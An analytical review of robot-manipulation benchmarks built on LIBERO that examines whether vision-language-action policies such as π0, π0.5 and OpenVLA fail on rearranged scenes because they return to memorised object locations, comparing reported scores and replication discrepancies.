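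To test this, Xing and colleagues built training sets from LIBERO's Spatial suite, each split into two halves with different ranges of viewpoints and different object positions. They tested the policies with the pairings swapped. When the halves contained little variety, the policies failed completely and performed the task that had gone with the viewpoint in training. More variety within each half, or less distance between the halves, reduced reliance on the shortcut in π0 and in MiniVLA, a smaller relative of OpenVLA.

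Variety in viewpoint helped only if it was independent of the task. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, MiniVLA's success on swapped pairings of task and viewpoint dropped to zero. Object positions in LIBERO have much the same structure, since they differ between some tasks but hardly vary within a single task.

The effect also appeared on a real arm. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on demonstrations of two objects, each filmed from a different viewpoint. When they swapped the viewpoints, π0 succeeded in only 20% of trials. Adding demonstrations of a third object from both viewpoints raised this to 75%. The work is indirect evidence about moved objects, though. Xing and colleagues could not measure how much object positions vary in Open X-Embodiment, and they did not identify which shortcuts policies trained on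 it rely on.

When objects are scattered widely, a policy can't succeed by going to a remembered location, but it may still ignore the instruction. In RoboTwin's block tasks, the policy has to find the blocks in the image, but each task has only one goal, so it can succeed without using the instruction. In two of these tasks, the demonstrations always start with the red block. Li and colleagues gave six trained policies the instruction "Pick up the blue block" in those scenes. In 100 runs, five of the policies never moved the blue block first, and they moved the red one first 99 times. The sixth, π0.5, had trained on the same demonstrations but moved the blue block first in 15 of 20 runs, so the demonstrations did not make every policy ignore the instruction. However, π0.5 was worse than the others at completing the original tasks.

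## What LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus tested and found

In October 2025, two research groups published altered versions of LIBERO to test how much policies' high scores on it depend on familiar scenes. Both versions move objects, among other changes, but their results seem to disagree. π0 almost never succeeds in LIBERO-PRO's Position test, yet it succeeds in about 70% of LIBERO-Plus's Layout variants. Much of this difference probably comes from how the two tests move objects. Both groups counted completed tasks, so their scores alone can't show whether the arm went to the demonstrated location when it failed.

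### How LIBERO-PRO changes a task

Zhou and colleagues write a task as

T = (ℓ, e, G), with e = (W, O, R₀)

where ℓ is the instruction, e is the environment and G is the condition for success. The environment consists of the visual surroundings W, the objects O and their starting arrangement R₀. Each test changes one part of the task. The Position test replaces R₀ and keeps everything else, including the instruction.

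They ran OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 for 50 episodes per task. These are the average success rates over the four suites:

| Test | What changes | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Colour, texture or size of objects | 93% | 91% | 96% |
| Wording | Instruction paraphrased, same meaning | 97% | 91% | 96% |
| Surroundings | Background, lighting or textures | 68% | 39% | 53% |
| Position | Where objects start | 0% | 0% | 21% |
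| Task | Requested object or action | 0% | 0% | 1% |

A policy that repeats a demonstrated movement can pass the appearance and wording tests, because every object is in its usual place and the task is the same. Zhou and colleagues therefore call the policies' robustness on these tests illusory. The warning is fair, but a policy that recognised the objects would pass too, so the high scores don't show whether a policy is recognising objects or repeating a movement. The high wording scores contradict the paper's introduction, which describes the policies as severely sensitive to even minimal paraphrasing.

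According to *RageVLA*, the released code for the Position test swaps the starting region of an object in the task with that of another object from a fixed list. Two to four objects change places. The test has no distance setting, so each object moves the distance between the swapped regions. A different object ends up at the old location, so an arm that goes there will usually find something to grasp.

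### The salad dressing episodes

Before running the full benchmark, Zhou and colleagues tried changes to individual tasks, mostly "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". They describe four changes that left the arm's path nearly the same:

- They replaced the salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup. The arm grasped the soup.
- They moved the requested object. The arm went toward its original location.
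- They removed the salad dressing. The arm reached for the place where it usually stood and closed on air.
- They replaced the instruction with nonsense such as "xxx" or "fdsgfdsgsd". The arm fetched the salad dressing as usual.

These episodes made the failure widely known, but they are only illustrations. Zhou and colleagues show still images and refer to "the model" without saying which one it was or how many attempts went the same way. The images could have come from an arm that returned to the old location in every episode or in only one of ten.

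Of the four changes, only moving the object gives the arm a new correct place to go. In the nonsense-instruction test, the salad dressing stood where it did in training, so the result shows that the scene was enough to trigger the usual task (a scene shortcut). The test leaves open what the arm would have done if the bottle had been moved.

In another variation, Zhou and colleagues used a similar-looking bottle of salad dressing that was not in the training set, and the policy picked it up. They interpreted this as a limited ability to generalise to new objects. As the soup episode suggests, an arm that went to the old location regardless of what was there would also have picked up the bottle.

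They also write that the arm goes to the remembered location even when the object has moved only slightly. That is too strong for π0.5. *RageVLA* reports that π0.5 still succeeded in 91% of episodes when the requested object was moved 7 cm along one axis in LIBERO-PRO's graded version of the test.

### Position scores by suite

OpenVLA scored 0% on the Position test in every suite. π0 also scored 0%, except for 10% on two Object tasks. π0.5 scored 38% on Goal, 20% on Spatial, 17% on Object and 8% on Long. The abstract's statement that performance "collapses to 0.0%" is right for OpenVLA, nearly right for π0 and wrong for π0.5. Three other VLAs on the benchmark's leaderboard scored close to zero, with best suite scores of 6% for MolmoAct, 2% for X-VLA and 0% for NORA.

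A few tasks account for most of π0.5's successes. Across the 30 tasks in Spatial, Object and Long, it scored zero on 19 and above 50% on five. In the Spatial suite, it succeeded in 98% of episodes with the bowl on the ramekin and 90% with the bowl on the cabinet, but in no more than 12% for any other bowl. An average of 20% here reflects a policy that handles some rearrangements and almost always fails with others, rather than one with a one-in-five chance with any given object.

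Which rearrangements it copes with is less certain, because the task-level results don't replicate well:

| Task in the Position test | π0.5, Zhou and colleagues | π0.5, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cream cheese | 0% success | 94% success |
| BBQ sauce | 100% success | never reached |
| Black bowl on the cabinet | 90% success | 0% success |
| Butter | 54% success | reached in 50% of episodes |
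| Salad dressing | 0% success | never reached |

The cream cheese and BBQ sauce labels appear to be swapped in one of the two sets of results, though a change in the released files could also explain the discrepancy. That swap would not explain the discrepancy for the bowl. The suite averages are more reliable. *RageVLA* reports 19.5% from its own run of the official π0.5 checkpoint on the Object suite, close to the original 17%.

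A low score counts against a policy only if the arm could have completed the task. It seems clear that the arm could complete the tasks in the Object suite. *SCOPE* (2026) reports results for systems in which a language model writes a control program for each task, and these completed every Object task in at least 92% of Position episodes. Some of these systems may have had an easier test, since *RageVLA* notes that one of them, ASPIRE, uses its own starting layouts and receives depth measurements. The *RageVLA* policy, which scored 94%, is better evidence because it ran on the released files with LIBERO's standard cameras.

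It is less certain that the rearranged tasks in the Goal, Long and Spatial suites are feasible. The program-writing systems almost never pushed the plate to the stove in the Goal suite (0% to 3.3%), so a VLA's zero on that task may be due more to the scene than to the policy. The *RageVLA* policy scored only 36% on Goal, 51% on Long and 53% on Spatial. It may be weaker on those suites, but its scores don't rule out that some of the rearranged scenes are unfair.

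### A flaw in the Task test

The Task scores are at or near zero for all three policies, but many of these episodes may never have given the policy the new instruction. The scores may therefore not be stronger evidence of memorisation than the Position scores.

The Task test rewrites the instruction and the goal inside each task's text file but leaves the file's name unchanged. *RageVLA* points out that the benchmark's loader takes the instruction from the file name, and that the usual evaluation programs pass this text to the policy. For example, the policy may receive "pick up the soup" while the simulator counts success only if the butter lands in the basket. *RoboDuo* (2026) describes success under these conditions as "near zero by construction". Zhou and colleagues' formula for the Task test, (ℓ, e, G′), also pairs the old instruction with a new goal. Others, such as *Zetta ζ* (2026),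 describe the test as redirecting the instruction, as most readers would assume it does.

*RoboDuo* says that the official leaderboard takes the instruction from the file name, but *RageVLA* says that the source can't be determined for each entry. *RageVLA* also cites an independent re-evaluation of π0.5 from a discussion thread. π0.5's Task score was 4% with the instruction from the file name and 26% with the instruction from inside the file, including 53% on Spatial and 10% on Object.

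π0.5 still fails most of the time when it receives the new instruction, but it follows the instruction more often than the published 1%. The Position scores don't have this problem because that test keeps the original instruction, so the file name gives the right text.

### What LIBERO-Plus changes

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a broader set of changes on ten policies. They varied the camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image quality and the object layout. They generated 500 variants per suite for each kind of change, or 14,000 in all. They then discarded the variants that all or most policies solved and balanced the rest, which left 10,030, including 1,525 in the Layout test.

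| Policy | Original | Layout test | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 31.6% | 44.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 77.1% | 20.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 72.3% | 23.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one policy for all suites | 97.6% | 73.2% | 24.4 |
| π0 | 94.2% | 70.4% | 23.8 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 70.3% | 15.2 |
| NORA | 87.9% | 63.9% | 24.0 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 39.4% | 39.7 |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 34.3% | 60.9 |
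| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 76.5% | 21.0 |

These scores come from the candidate variants, before filtering removed the easy ones. The filtering made little difference, although it should lower the scores. On the final Layout test, π0 scored 68.9% and OpenVLA-OFT scored 74.2%.

In the table, UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT differ by about two points on the original tasks but by more than 40 on Layout, which is a reason not to treat all VLAs alike. OpenVLA-OFT loses only five points on Layout without a wrist camera, so the camera does not seem to be the main reason for the strong scores, although it could guide the gripper over the last few centimetres to a moved object.

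Changes that didn't alter the objects often lowered success rates more. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8% with a new camera viewpoint and to 6.6% with a new starting pose for the arm.

### Added objects and displaced targets

The Layout score in *LIBERO-Plus* combines two changes. One adds unfamiliar objects from a set of 416, with one to five added in the supplement's examples. The other moves the requested object, and only this change tests whether a policy reaches for a remembered location.

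Fei and colleagues used a chart to compare the effects of adding objects and moving the target, but their tables of scores do not separate the two. They report that added objects reduced success only marginally for π0, π0-FAST, RIPT-VLA, UniVLA and WorldVLA, while moving the target caused a significant drop. They concluded (Finding 5) that current VLAs "exhibit positional bias rather than genuine semantic understanding of objects".

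Displacing the target reduced performance more than clutter did, which suggests that the object's position matters in its own right. If both had reduced performance equally, the policies might just have been sensitive to any unfamiliar scene.

However, the displacement variants also randomly change the target's height and its orientation about all three axes. A carton lying at an odd angle can be harder to grasp even if the arm goes straight to it. Fei and colleagues give ranges for other changes, such as 2 to 10 degrees for the camera's orientation, but they don't specify how far the targets move, so it is hard to say how large a displacement these policies can tolerate.

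Their evidence that policies have learned to focus on the target object is weaker still. They infer this from policies ignoring added objects, but a policy that always goes to the demonstrated location would ignore them too, unless one got in the way.

The pictured failures in the Layout test have several causes. In one, the policy mistakes a nearby object for the plate. In another, the arm hits an added object because it doesn't turn enough. The third is described only as a failure to locate an object that has moved. None of these failures comes with a count, so the share of Layout failures in which the policy reached for the object's demonstrated location is unknown.

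A small real-robot experiment in the supplement gave similar results. A robot picking up cookies succeeded 66.7% of the time in the original setup and 33.3% on average across three levels of layout change. The scores differ in steps of 20 points, which suggests about five trials per level. The supplement does not report where the arm went.

### Changing the instruction and blacking out the cameras

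Fei and colleagues also gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction to test whether policies needed the instruction at all, and its success on the Object suite was largely unchanged. This fits the nonsense-instruction episode from Zhou and colleagues and extends it to a whole suite. In the Object suite, a policy can identify the task from the image.

They report a significant drop only on the Long suite. This is surprising because all ten Goal tasks start from the same scene, so a policy without an instruction can't tell whether to open the drawer or move the bowl. Their rewording test is more consistent with the Goal tasks depending on the instruction. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT scored 99.0% on Object but only 53.2% on Goal.

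In another test, they kept the scene and changed both the requested object and the goal. Success dropped nearly to zero. In almost every episode that they examined, the arm carried out the original task:

| New request | What the arm picked up |
|---|---|
| Butter | Alphabet soup |
| Tomato sauce | Butter |
| Salad dressing | Chocolate pudding |
| Milk | Cream cheese |

This is clearer evidence of a scene shortcut than LIBERO-PRO's Task scores, because Fei and colleagues looked at what the arm did and not only at whether it succeeded. But it doesn't show whether the arm was reaching for the soup or for the soup's demonstrated location, because the soup had not been moved. A policy that recognised the soup but ignored the word "butter" would behave the same way.

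In the 2025 abstract, Fei and colleagues went further and wrote that the policies tend to ignore language instructions completely. They dropped that claim from the abstract when they published the work at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2026. The claim was already too broad for the original data, because rewording the instructions would not have lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score on Goal so much if the policy ignored them completely.

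Fei and colleagues also tested the policies with black camera images. Success fell to nearly zero when every image was black, but three policies still succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of episodes when only the main camera was black. They conclude that the wrist camera provides stable close-range information. Another possibility is that the policies moved toward a roughly remembered location and used the wrist camera to finish the grasp. The objects had not moved, so a remembered location would have brought the gripper close. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the wrist camera may have shown the object from early in the episode.

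### Why Position scores are so much lower than Layout scores

π0 makes the best comparison because both groups tested an official checkpoint, whereas "OpenVLA" may not mean the same policy in the two benchmarks.

| Suite | π0, Position test | π0, Layout test |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0% | 89.1% |
| Object | 2% | 76.2% |
| Long | 0% | 69.6% |
| Goal | 0% | 44.7% |

Part of the gap comes from the variants that only add objects. These variants leave the target at its demonstrated location, so a policy that always reached for that location could pass many Layout variants, but it would score zero on a fair version of the Position test.

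The size of the displacement probably matters too. Swaps can move an object a long way, such as 22 cm for the cream cheese. The Layout test has to preserve the relations named in the instruction, so a bowl "next to the cookie box" must stay next to it. That should keep many displacements in the Spatial suite short, and π0's Layout score is highest in that suite. π0.5's results also suggest that distance matters, since it succeeded in 91% of episodes after a 7 cm shift but only 19.5% after a swap.

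Swapping another object into the target's old location may itself make failure more likely, because an arm that grasps the substitute can carry it to the basket without any sign of an error. If the location is empty, the gripper closes on nothing, which may prompt another try. The tests differ in how far the target moves, what occupies its old location and what share of variants move it at all, so the published scores can't show how much each factor contributes.

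π0 scored 0% on LIBERO-PRO's Position test, but its 70% on LIBERO-Plus's Layout test shows that it can still succeed after some rearrangements of the scene. Some Layout variants leave the target in place, so the 70% overstates how well π0 copes with moved targets.

### From low scores to "rote memorization"

Zhou and colleagues conclude that high LIBERO scores largely reflect rote memorisation. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

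1. VLAs score above 90% on the original tasks.
2. The test scenes are almost identical to the demonstrations, so a policy could get these scores by repeating what it learned there.
3. When objects move, success drops to near zero, although the tasks are still possible.
4. A policy that located the requested object would still succeed.
5. The high scores therefore come from memorised movements.

It is well established that LIBERO's test scenes closely match its training scenes, and audits of their starting positions support this. Success rates do drop for OpenVLA and π0 when objects are rearranged. π0.5's success rate also drops sharply, but not to zero. It succeeded in 98% of episodes on one rearranged task, which a policy that had only memorised movements should not do unless the new arrangement happened to suit one of them.

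The weakest step is the claim that a policy which located the object would succeed. Leaving aside second attempts, success requires several things in a row:

P(success) = P(reach) × P(grasp, given a reach) × P(placement, given a grasp)

A score of zero shows that at least one of these is zero, but not which one. In the black-bowl task described earlier, π0.5 gripped the correct bowl every time, yet its success rate alone looks like perfect evidence of memorisation.

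The salad dressing episodes are meant to supply the missing evidence, because they show where the arm went. But they come from a handful of scenes, while the conclusion covers all the failures in 40 tasks. To support that conclusion, someone would have to record where the gripper closed in many episodes, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2026.

A policy that has "memorised" a task might be replaying a fixed sequence of movements, steering toward a stored location, or using the image to find whatever object is near that location. The LIBERO-Plus results are some evidence against simple versions of the first two. A policy that only replayed movements wouldn't need images, so black cameras or a new viewpoint wouldn't affect it, but these policies did badly with both. A policy that steered toward a stored location would work from any starting pose, but π0 failed in most episodes when the arm started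 in a new one.

These results are only suggestive because a network can behave erratically on any input far from its training data. A policy with a stored location might still produce useless movements after a black image or a strange starting pose. The safest reading is that the policies rely heavily on familiar-looking input, and that a stored location is part of that reliance.

Zhou and colleagues write in one place that the models fail to show "genuine task understanding" and elsewhere, more cautiously, that performance "may rely heavily on superficial regularities". The cautious claim is much easier to defend. The Position scores show that a high LIBERO score does not predict success after a swap, which is important even if many of the failures turn out to have other causes.

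### What changed in LIBERO-Pro2.0

The same group at Huazhong University of Science and Technology took the more careful position in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026). The paper describes the same kinds of episode, with the object replaced, removed or moved and the instruction turned into nonsense, but says that such observations "do not by themselves establish memorization as the underlying failure mechanism".

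LIBERO-Pro2.0 also has a different design, with 22 changes that apply before an episode starts and 20 that happen while the robot is working. It reserves eight tasks for testing, two from each suite, and releases altered versions of the other 32 for training. In six rounds of checks, reviewers watched π0.5 attempt every altered task twice per round, and corrected or removed invalid scenes. These checks should reduce the problem of impossible tasks, which may have affected the original Position scores.

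Seventeen policies took part. On the two Goal tasks reserved for testing, the success rates after a change in the object's starting pose were:

| Policy | Success |
|---|---|
| π0.5 | 73.3% |
| MolmoAct2 | 73.3% |
| π0-FAST | 55.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 33.3% |
| X-VLA | 23.3% |
| π0 | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA | 1.7% |

The weakest policies still fail almost completely, but the strongest succeed in most episodes. These numbers don't replace the original Position scores, because the tasks and displacements are different. π0 averaged only 63.8% on the eight unaltered tasks, so its 3.3% may overstate the effect of the new pose.

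LIBERO-Pro2.0 adds a more informative test in which the object moves during the episode. The policy either continues to receive new images or repeatedly receives the last image from before the move. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 5.4% of episodes with new images and 0.0% with the repeated image.

For comparison, the same test was run with nothing moved, and *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports the difference between the two benefits:

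(5.4 − 0.0) − (benefit of new images when nothing moves) = −46.1

The benefit of new images when nothing moves is therefore 51.5 percentage points. OpenVLA-OFT depends heavily on them in this case, so it is not replaying a fixed sequence of movements. But when the object moves, new images rarely help it complete the task. This is consistent with the policy using images to control a movement toward a predetermined location, although it could also have followed the object and then failed to grasp it.

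## How often policies return to the demonstrated location

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues published counts of where six policies first closed the gripper. When two objects were swapped in LIBERO's Object suite, five of the six policies went to the old location almost every time, and π0.5 did so in about 60% of episodes. In the Spatial suite, however, all six usually gripped the right object first, so how often a policy returns to the demonstrated location depends at least as much on the test as on the policy.

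### First closes in the Object suite

The most direct count covers five Object tasks from the Position test. Zhang and colleagues used 20 starting states per task. They ran four of the policies twice from each state, with different random noise each time, and ran OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA once.

| Policy | Episodes | Returns | Reaches | Closed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
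| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 199 | 0 | 1 |
| π0 | 200 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 121 | 42 | 37 |

The first five policies returned to the demonstrated location in 796 of 800 episodes and never reached the requested object. They can do these tasks in the original scenes, where π0, for example, reached the requested object in all 200 episodes.

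LIBERO's starting states for these objects hardly differ, so 40 episodes of one task are close to 40 repeats of the same scene. The 800 episodes are therefore not fully independent, and the result is more safely read as five policies failing in the same way on five scenes.

A larger run, with 50 episodes on each of the ten Object tasks, gave nearly the same result. Each of the five policies returned to the demonstrated location in 466 to 496 of 500 episodes, or 93% to 99%. OpenVLA-OFT reached the requested object once, TurboVLA reached it four times, and the other three never did. OpenVLA-OFT's returns are not specific to one checkpoint, because the first run used a checkpoint trained for the Object suite and the larger run used one trained for all four suites.

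π0.5 returned in 61% of the episodes in the table, reached the object in 21% and closed somewhere else in 19%. Counting every episode without a reach as a return would have put its return rate at 79%. The figures are fairly stable. In a repeat with 250 episodes on the same five tasks, π0.5 returned in 154 (62%) and reached the object in 60 (24%). Over all ten tasks its reach rate was 22.0%, and 22.6% with different random noise.

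These averages combine objects that π0.5 reached at very different rates. It reached the cream cheese in every episode, the butter in 50% of episodes, the alphabet soup in 42%, and the orange juice in 28%. It never reached any of the other six objects.

Zhang and colleagues tested only six policies. They did not test the original OpenVLA or include X-VLA, which did much worse than π0.5 when Ide and colleagues moved the Object targets by 4 to 12 cm. They also left out the Long suite because its tasks have two stages.

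### Goal, Spatial and Layout

The same measurements look very different in other tests. Each cell lists the reach rate, then the success rate, both in percent.

| Policy | Position, Object | Position, Goal | Position, Spatial | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.2 / 0.6 | 29.6 / 0.0 | 85.4 / 27.6 | 87.7 / 72.6 |
| SmolVLA | 0.0 / 0.0 | 24.8 / 0.0 | 88.8 / 0.0 | 88.5 / 60.0 |
| TurboVLA | 0.8 / 0.2 | 31.6 / 1.0 | 71.2 / 16.2 | 88.1 / 73.2 |
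| π0-FAST | 0.0 / 0.0 | 48.6 / 4.6 | 90.0 / 29.0 | 91.1 / 74.3 |
| π0 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 22.8 / 14.0 | 90.0 / 8.4 | 90.4 / 76.9 |
| π0.5 | 22.0 / 16.6 | 75.8 / 33.2 | 90.0 / 45.2 | 94.5 / 85.8 |

SmolVLA never reached a moved grocery item, but it gripped the right bowl first in 88.8% of the Spatial episodes. Many of the Spatial swaps may leave the requested bowl close to its usual place and move something else, such as the plate. That seems more plausible than SmolVLA being able to locate moved bowls but not moved cartons. It is hard to confirm because Zhang and colleagues list how far the requested object moved only for the Object suite.

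The results for individual tasks fit this explanation. In six of the ten Spatial tasks, all six policies gripped the right bowl first at least 98% of the time. In the task where the right bowl was the one on the cookie box, no policy gripped it first in more than 4% of episodes. If gripping the right bowl first depended mainly on how well each policy locates objects, the policies should differ more within a task.

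In the Goal suite, all six policies reached the bowl in at least 94% of episodes when the task was to put it in the top drawer, but none ever reached the cream cheese when the task was to put it in the bowl. The policies differed more on other Goal tasks. When the bowl had to go on the stove, π0.5 reached it every time and OpenVLA-OFT in 98% of episodes, while π0 reached it in 6% and SmolVLA and TurboVLA never did.

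Even for π0.5, the best of the six policies, reach is close to all-or-nothing on each task. Across the 30 tasks in the three suites, it reached the requested object at least 98% of the time in 17, never in nine, and at rates in between in only four. Its average reach rate of 62.6% mostly reflects how many scenes of each kind the test contains, so a different selection of swaps could easily give 30% or 90%.

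Zhang and colleagues counted returns only for Object tasks, so low reach rates in the other suites are weaker evidence of returns. In the Spatial suite, for instance, the gripper might have closed on the second black bowl instead of returning to the demonstrated location. Some of the failures to reach the object in the Goal suite are probably returns, but their number is unknown.

Some variants of the Layout test leave the target in place, so the true reach rate for displaced targets is probably lower than the test's 88% to 95%.

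### Failures after the right first grasp

In the Spatial suite, SmolVLA gripped the right bowl first in 444 of 500 episodes but never completed the task, so about 89% of its failures came after the arm had found the bowl. On the original Spatial tasks, it succeeds 85.0% of the time. If the swap moved the plate, the arm may have carried the bowl to the plate's old location, much as π0.5 followed familiar placement paths in Chen and colleagues' experiment. This is a guess, because Zhang and colleagues did not record where the arm released the bowl.

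For π0.5, their counts are detailed enough to divide the Position failures into those that began without a reach and those that came after one:

| Suite (500 episodes each) | Failures | No reach | Reach, then failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 417 | 390 | 27 |
| Goal | 334 | 121 | 213 |
| Spatial | 274 | 50 | 224 |

In the Object suite, 94% of the failures began without a reach, compared with only 18% in the Spatial suite. Improving π0.5's score would require changing where the arm first goes in Object and what happens after the grasp in Spatial.

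As in the Spatial suite, most failures in the Layout test happened after a correct first grasp or contact. This was true of all six policies. OpenVLA-OFT failed in 27.4% of Layout episodes but failed to reach the object in only 12.3%, so at most 45% of its failures could have begun with the gripper first closing in the wrong place. The limit is 39% for π0.5 and 29% for SmolVLA. These figures weaken the case that returns to the demonstrated location are the main reason Layout scores drop. Fei and colleagues came close to that explanation when they attributed the drop to positional bias.

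Some of the later failures may be the fault of the scenes. In six of the 20 Goal and Spatial tasks, none of the ten policies and variants that Zhang and colleagues tested succeeded even once, including two whose training was meant to make them follow instructions better. The six tasks are:

- open the middle drawer
- put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet
- put the bowl on top of the cabinet
- push the plate to the front of the stove
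- move the black bowl that is next to the cookie box
- move the black bowl that is on the wooden cabinet

π0.5 never reached the drawer. In the other five tasks, it reached the requested object in 60% to 100% of episodes and then failed every time. These tasks account for 130 of its 213 late failures on Goal and 100 of its 224 on Spatial.

Leaving out the six tasks raises π0.5's success rate after a reach from 44% to 67% on Goal and from 50% to 65% on Spatial, much closer to its 75% on Object. The six tasks may still be possible, since the control programs in *SCOPE* occasionally pushed the plate to the stove, but a zero on one of them is weak evidence about any particular policy.

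### How well the original scores replicate

Because Zhang and colleagues ran the Position test again, their results are also a check on the 2025 scores from Zhou and colleagues. π0.5's averages are close for two suites: 16.6% compared with 17% on Object, and 33.2% compared with 38% on Goal. On Spatial, the re-run gives 45.2%, more than twice the original 20%, and the individual tasks hardly agree at all:

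| Black bowl's place in the instruction | Zhou and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Table centre | 0% | 100% |
| Next to the plate | 0% | 98% |
| Between the plate and the ramekin | 2% | 92% |
| In the top drawer | 0% | 54% |
| On the ramekin | 98% | 86% |
| Next to the ramekin | 12% | 22% |
| On the wooden cabinet | 90% | 0% |
| On the stove | 2% | 0% |
| Next to the cookie box | 0% | 0% |
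| On the cookie box | 0% | 0% |

Random variation can't produce differences this large with 50 episodes per task. Both groups ran official checkpoints of π0.5, so a difference in the scenes is the more likely cause. π0's results support this. Zhou and colleagues reported that π0 scored zero on every Spatial task, but in the re-run it succeeded 82% of the time with the bowl next to the plate. π0.5 also improved from zero on that task, so the re-run probably used an easier version of it.

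π0's score on Goal also changed, from 0% to 14.0%. It succeeded in 58% of episodes when the task was to open the top drawer and put the bowl inside. A reader who knows only the original scores would conclude that π0 fails after almost any rearrangement. The re-run shows that it fails on nearly all Object swaps and copes with a few in the other suites.

Layout scores replicate better. OpenVLA-OFT scored 72.6% in the re-run and 74.2% in Fei and colleagues' original results. π0 scored 76.9% in the re-run and 68.9% in the original results.

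The disagreements show how much a single task's result can depend on the exact scene files. The finding that five policies return almost every time is more reliable, because it holds over ten Object tasks. The percentages for π0.5 could change considerably with another version of the scenes.

### Returns when only the request changes

An arm can return to a demonstrated location even if nobody has rearranged the scene. Zhang and colleagues left five Object scenes unchanged but gave the policy the instruction for a different object in view. They chose scenes where that object was not in the location shown in its own demonstrations. The gripper could therefore close on the requested object, at that object's demonstrated location, or at the location used in the scene's usual task.

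| Policy | Scene's usual place | Requested object's demonstrated location (return) | Requested object (reach) | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA have a return rate of zero here, although both went to the scene's usual place in every episode (a scene shortcut). In the Position test, the scene's usual place is also the requested object's demonstrated location, so that test counts scene shortcuts as returns too.

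π0.5 did worse in this test than after a swap. It reached the requested object in only two of 200 episodes, compared with 42 of 200 in the Position test. It returned more often too, in 79% of episodes. Whatever allows π0.5 to find some relocated objects helped it very little when the objects stood where they usually do and the request was new.

LIBERO-PRO's Task test, which also changes the request, gives reach rates of 0% to 13% on Object, 23% to 65% on Goal and 11% to 64% on Spatial. A few requests again largely determine the averages. SmolVLA, π0-FAST and π0 each have a reach rate of 10% on Object because they reached the alphabet soup in all 50 of its episodes and never reached the other nine objects. The soup may be at its demonstrated location in that scene. If so, the policies could have reached it without visual grounding.

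However, a policy that rarely reaches the requested object is not always returning to the demonstrated location, as results on LIBERO-CF show. Zhang and colleagues also ran π0.5 on this benchmark of altered instructions, which Fang and colleagues created. Five of its Spatial tasks ask for the ramekin, which serves only as a landmark in the Spatial demonstrations. π0.5 gripped the ramekin first in one of 250 episodes. On another part of LIBERO-CF, which asks for unfamiliar objects such as a banana or a Coke can, it reached the requested object in 15.5% of episodes.

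No LIBERO demonstration shows where to grasp a requested ramekin or banana, so π0.5 has no demonstrated location to return to for either object. It still mostly failed to reach them. It may have gone to the scene's usual object, or it may never have learned to connect these names with a grasp. A reader who saw only the low reach rate could easily mistake this for the failure seen with moved objects.

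### Other simulated tests

Several other benchmarks confirm that VLAs struggle with new arrangements, but most measure success rather than how often the policy returns to the demonstrated location. *LIBERO-Gen*, for example, separates new combinations of familiar elements from entirely new surroundings. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that π0.5 did best, with success rates of 64.0% on new spatial combinations and 21.2% on new task combinations. It names "action binding collapse" as one of two main types of failure. These failures may well include some returns to the demonstrated location, but the two success rates don't measure how many.

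*LIBERO-X* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests policies at increasing levels of difficulty on abilities including spatial generalisation and object recognition. The graded levels make it easier to see when a policy starts to fail, but a record of where the arm went is still needed to show whether it returned to the demonstrated location.

*AxisGuide* (2026) measures reaching more directly. It presents a method for relating the robot's directions of movement to the camera image, and tests it by moving a black bowl in simulation. An episode counts as a success as soon as the gripper touches the bowl, even if the robot then drops or misplaces it. SmolVLA succeeded mostly when the bowl was near positions in its training data, which formed several clusters. With AxisGuide, the same policy also reached positions between the clusters.

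This is good evidence, from a test other than the LIBERO-PRO swaps, that SmolVLA's trouble with moved objects starts before the grasp. It also suggests that the failure does not depend on a substitute object at the old location. The contact rate does not show whether the arm went to the nearest cluster when it missed the bowl or went somewhere else.

Emukpere and colleagues gradually loosened the limits on where each object could appear, which made the demonstrated location less informative. Success dropped sharply as they did so. They also tested the policies on pairings of object and region that they had left out of training. Performance on these was poor even when the positions varied little, as one would expect if the policies had tied each object's name to a region.

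The distance measure doesn't show how often policies return to the demonstrated location. In the fully random condition, a return isn't well defined, because the object appeared all over the table in the demonstrations. π0.5 still rarely finished near the requested object in that condition, so some failures to find an object must have a cause other than memory of a single location.

*Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) describes a test with only one object in view. The instruction named either that object or an absent one, and in 20 attempts per pairing, the policies picked up the visible object almost regardless of which was named. This resembles the LIBERO-PRO episode in which an arm asked for salad dressing took the soup. But the single-object grasps should not count as returns to the demonstrated location, because the arm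 may have located the object correctly in the image.

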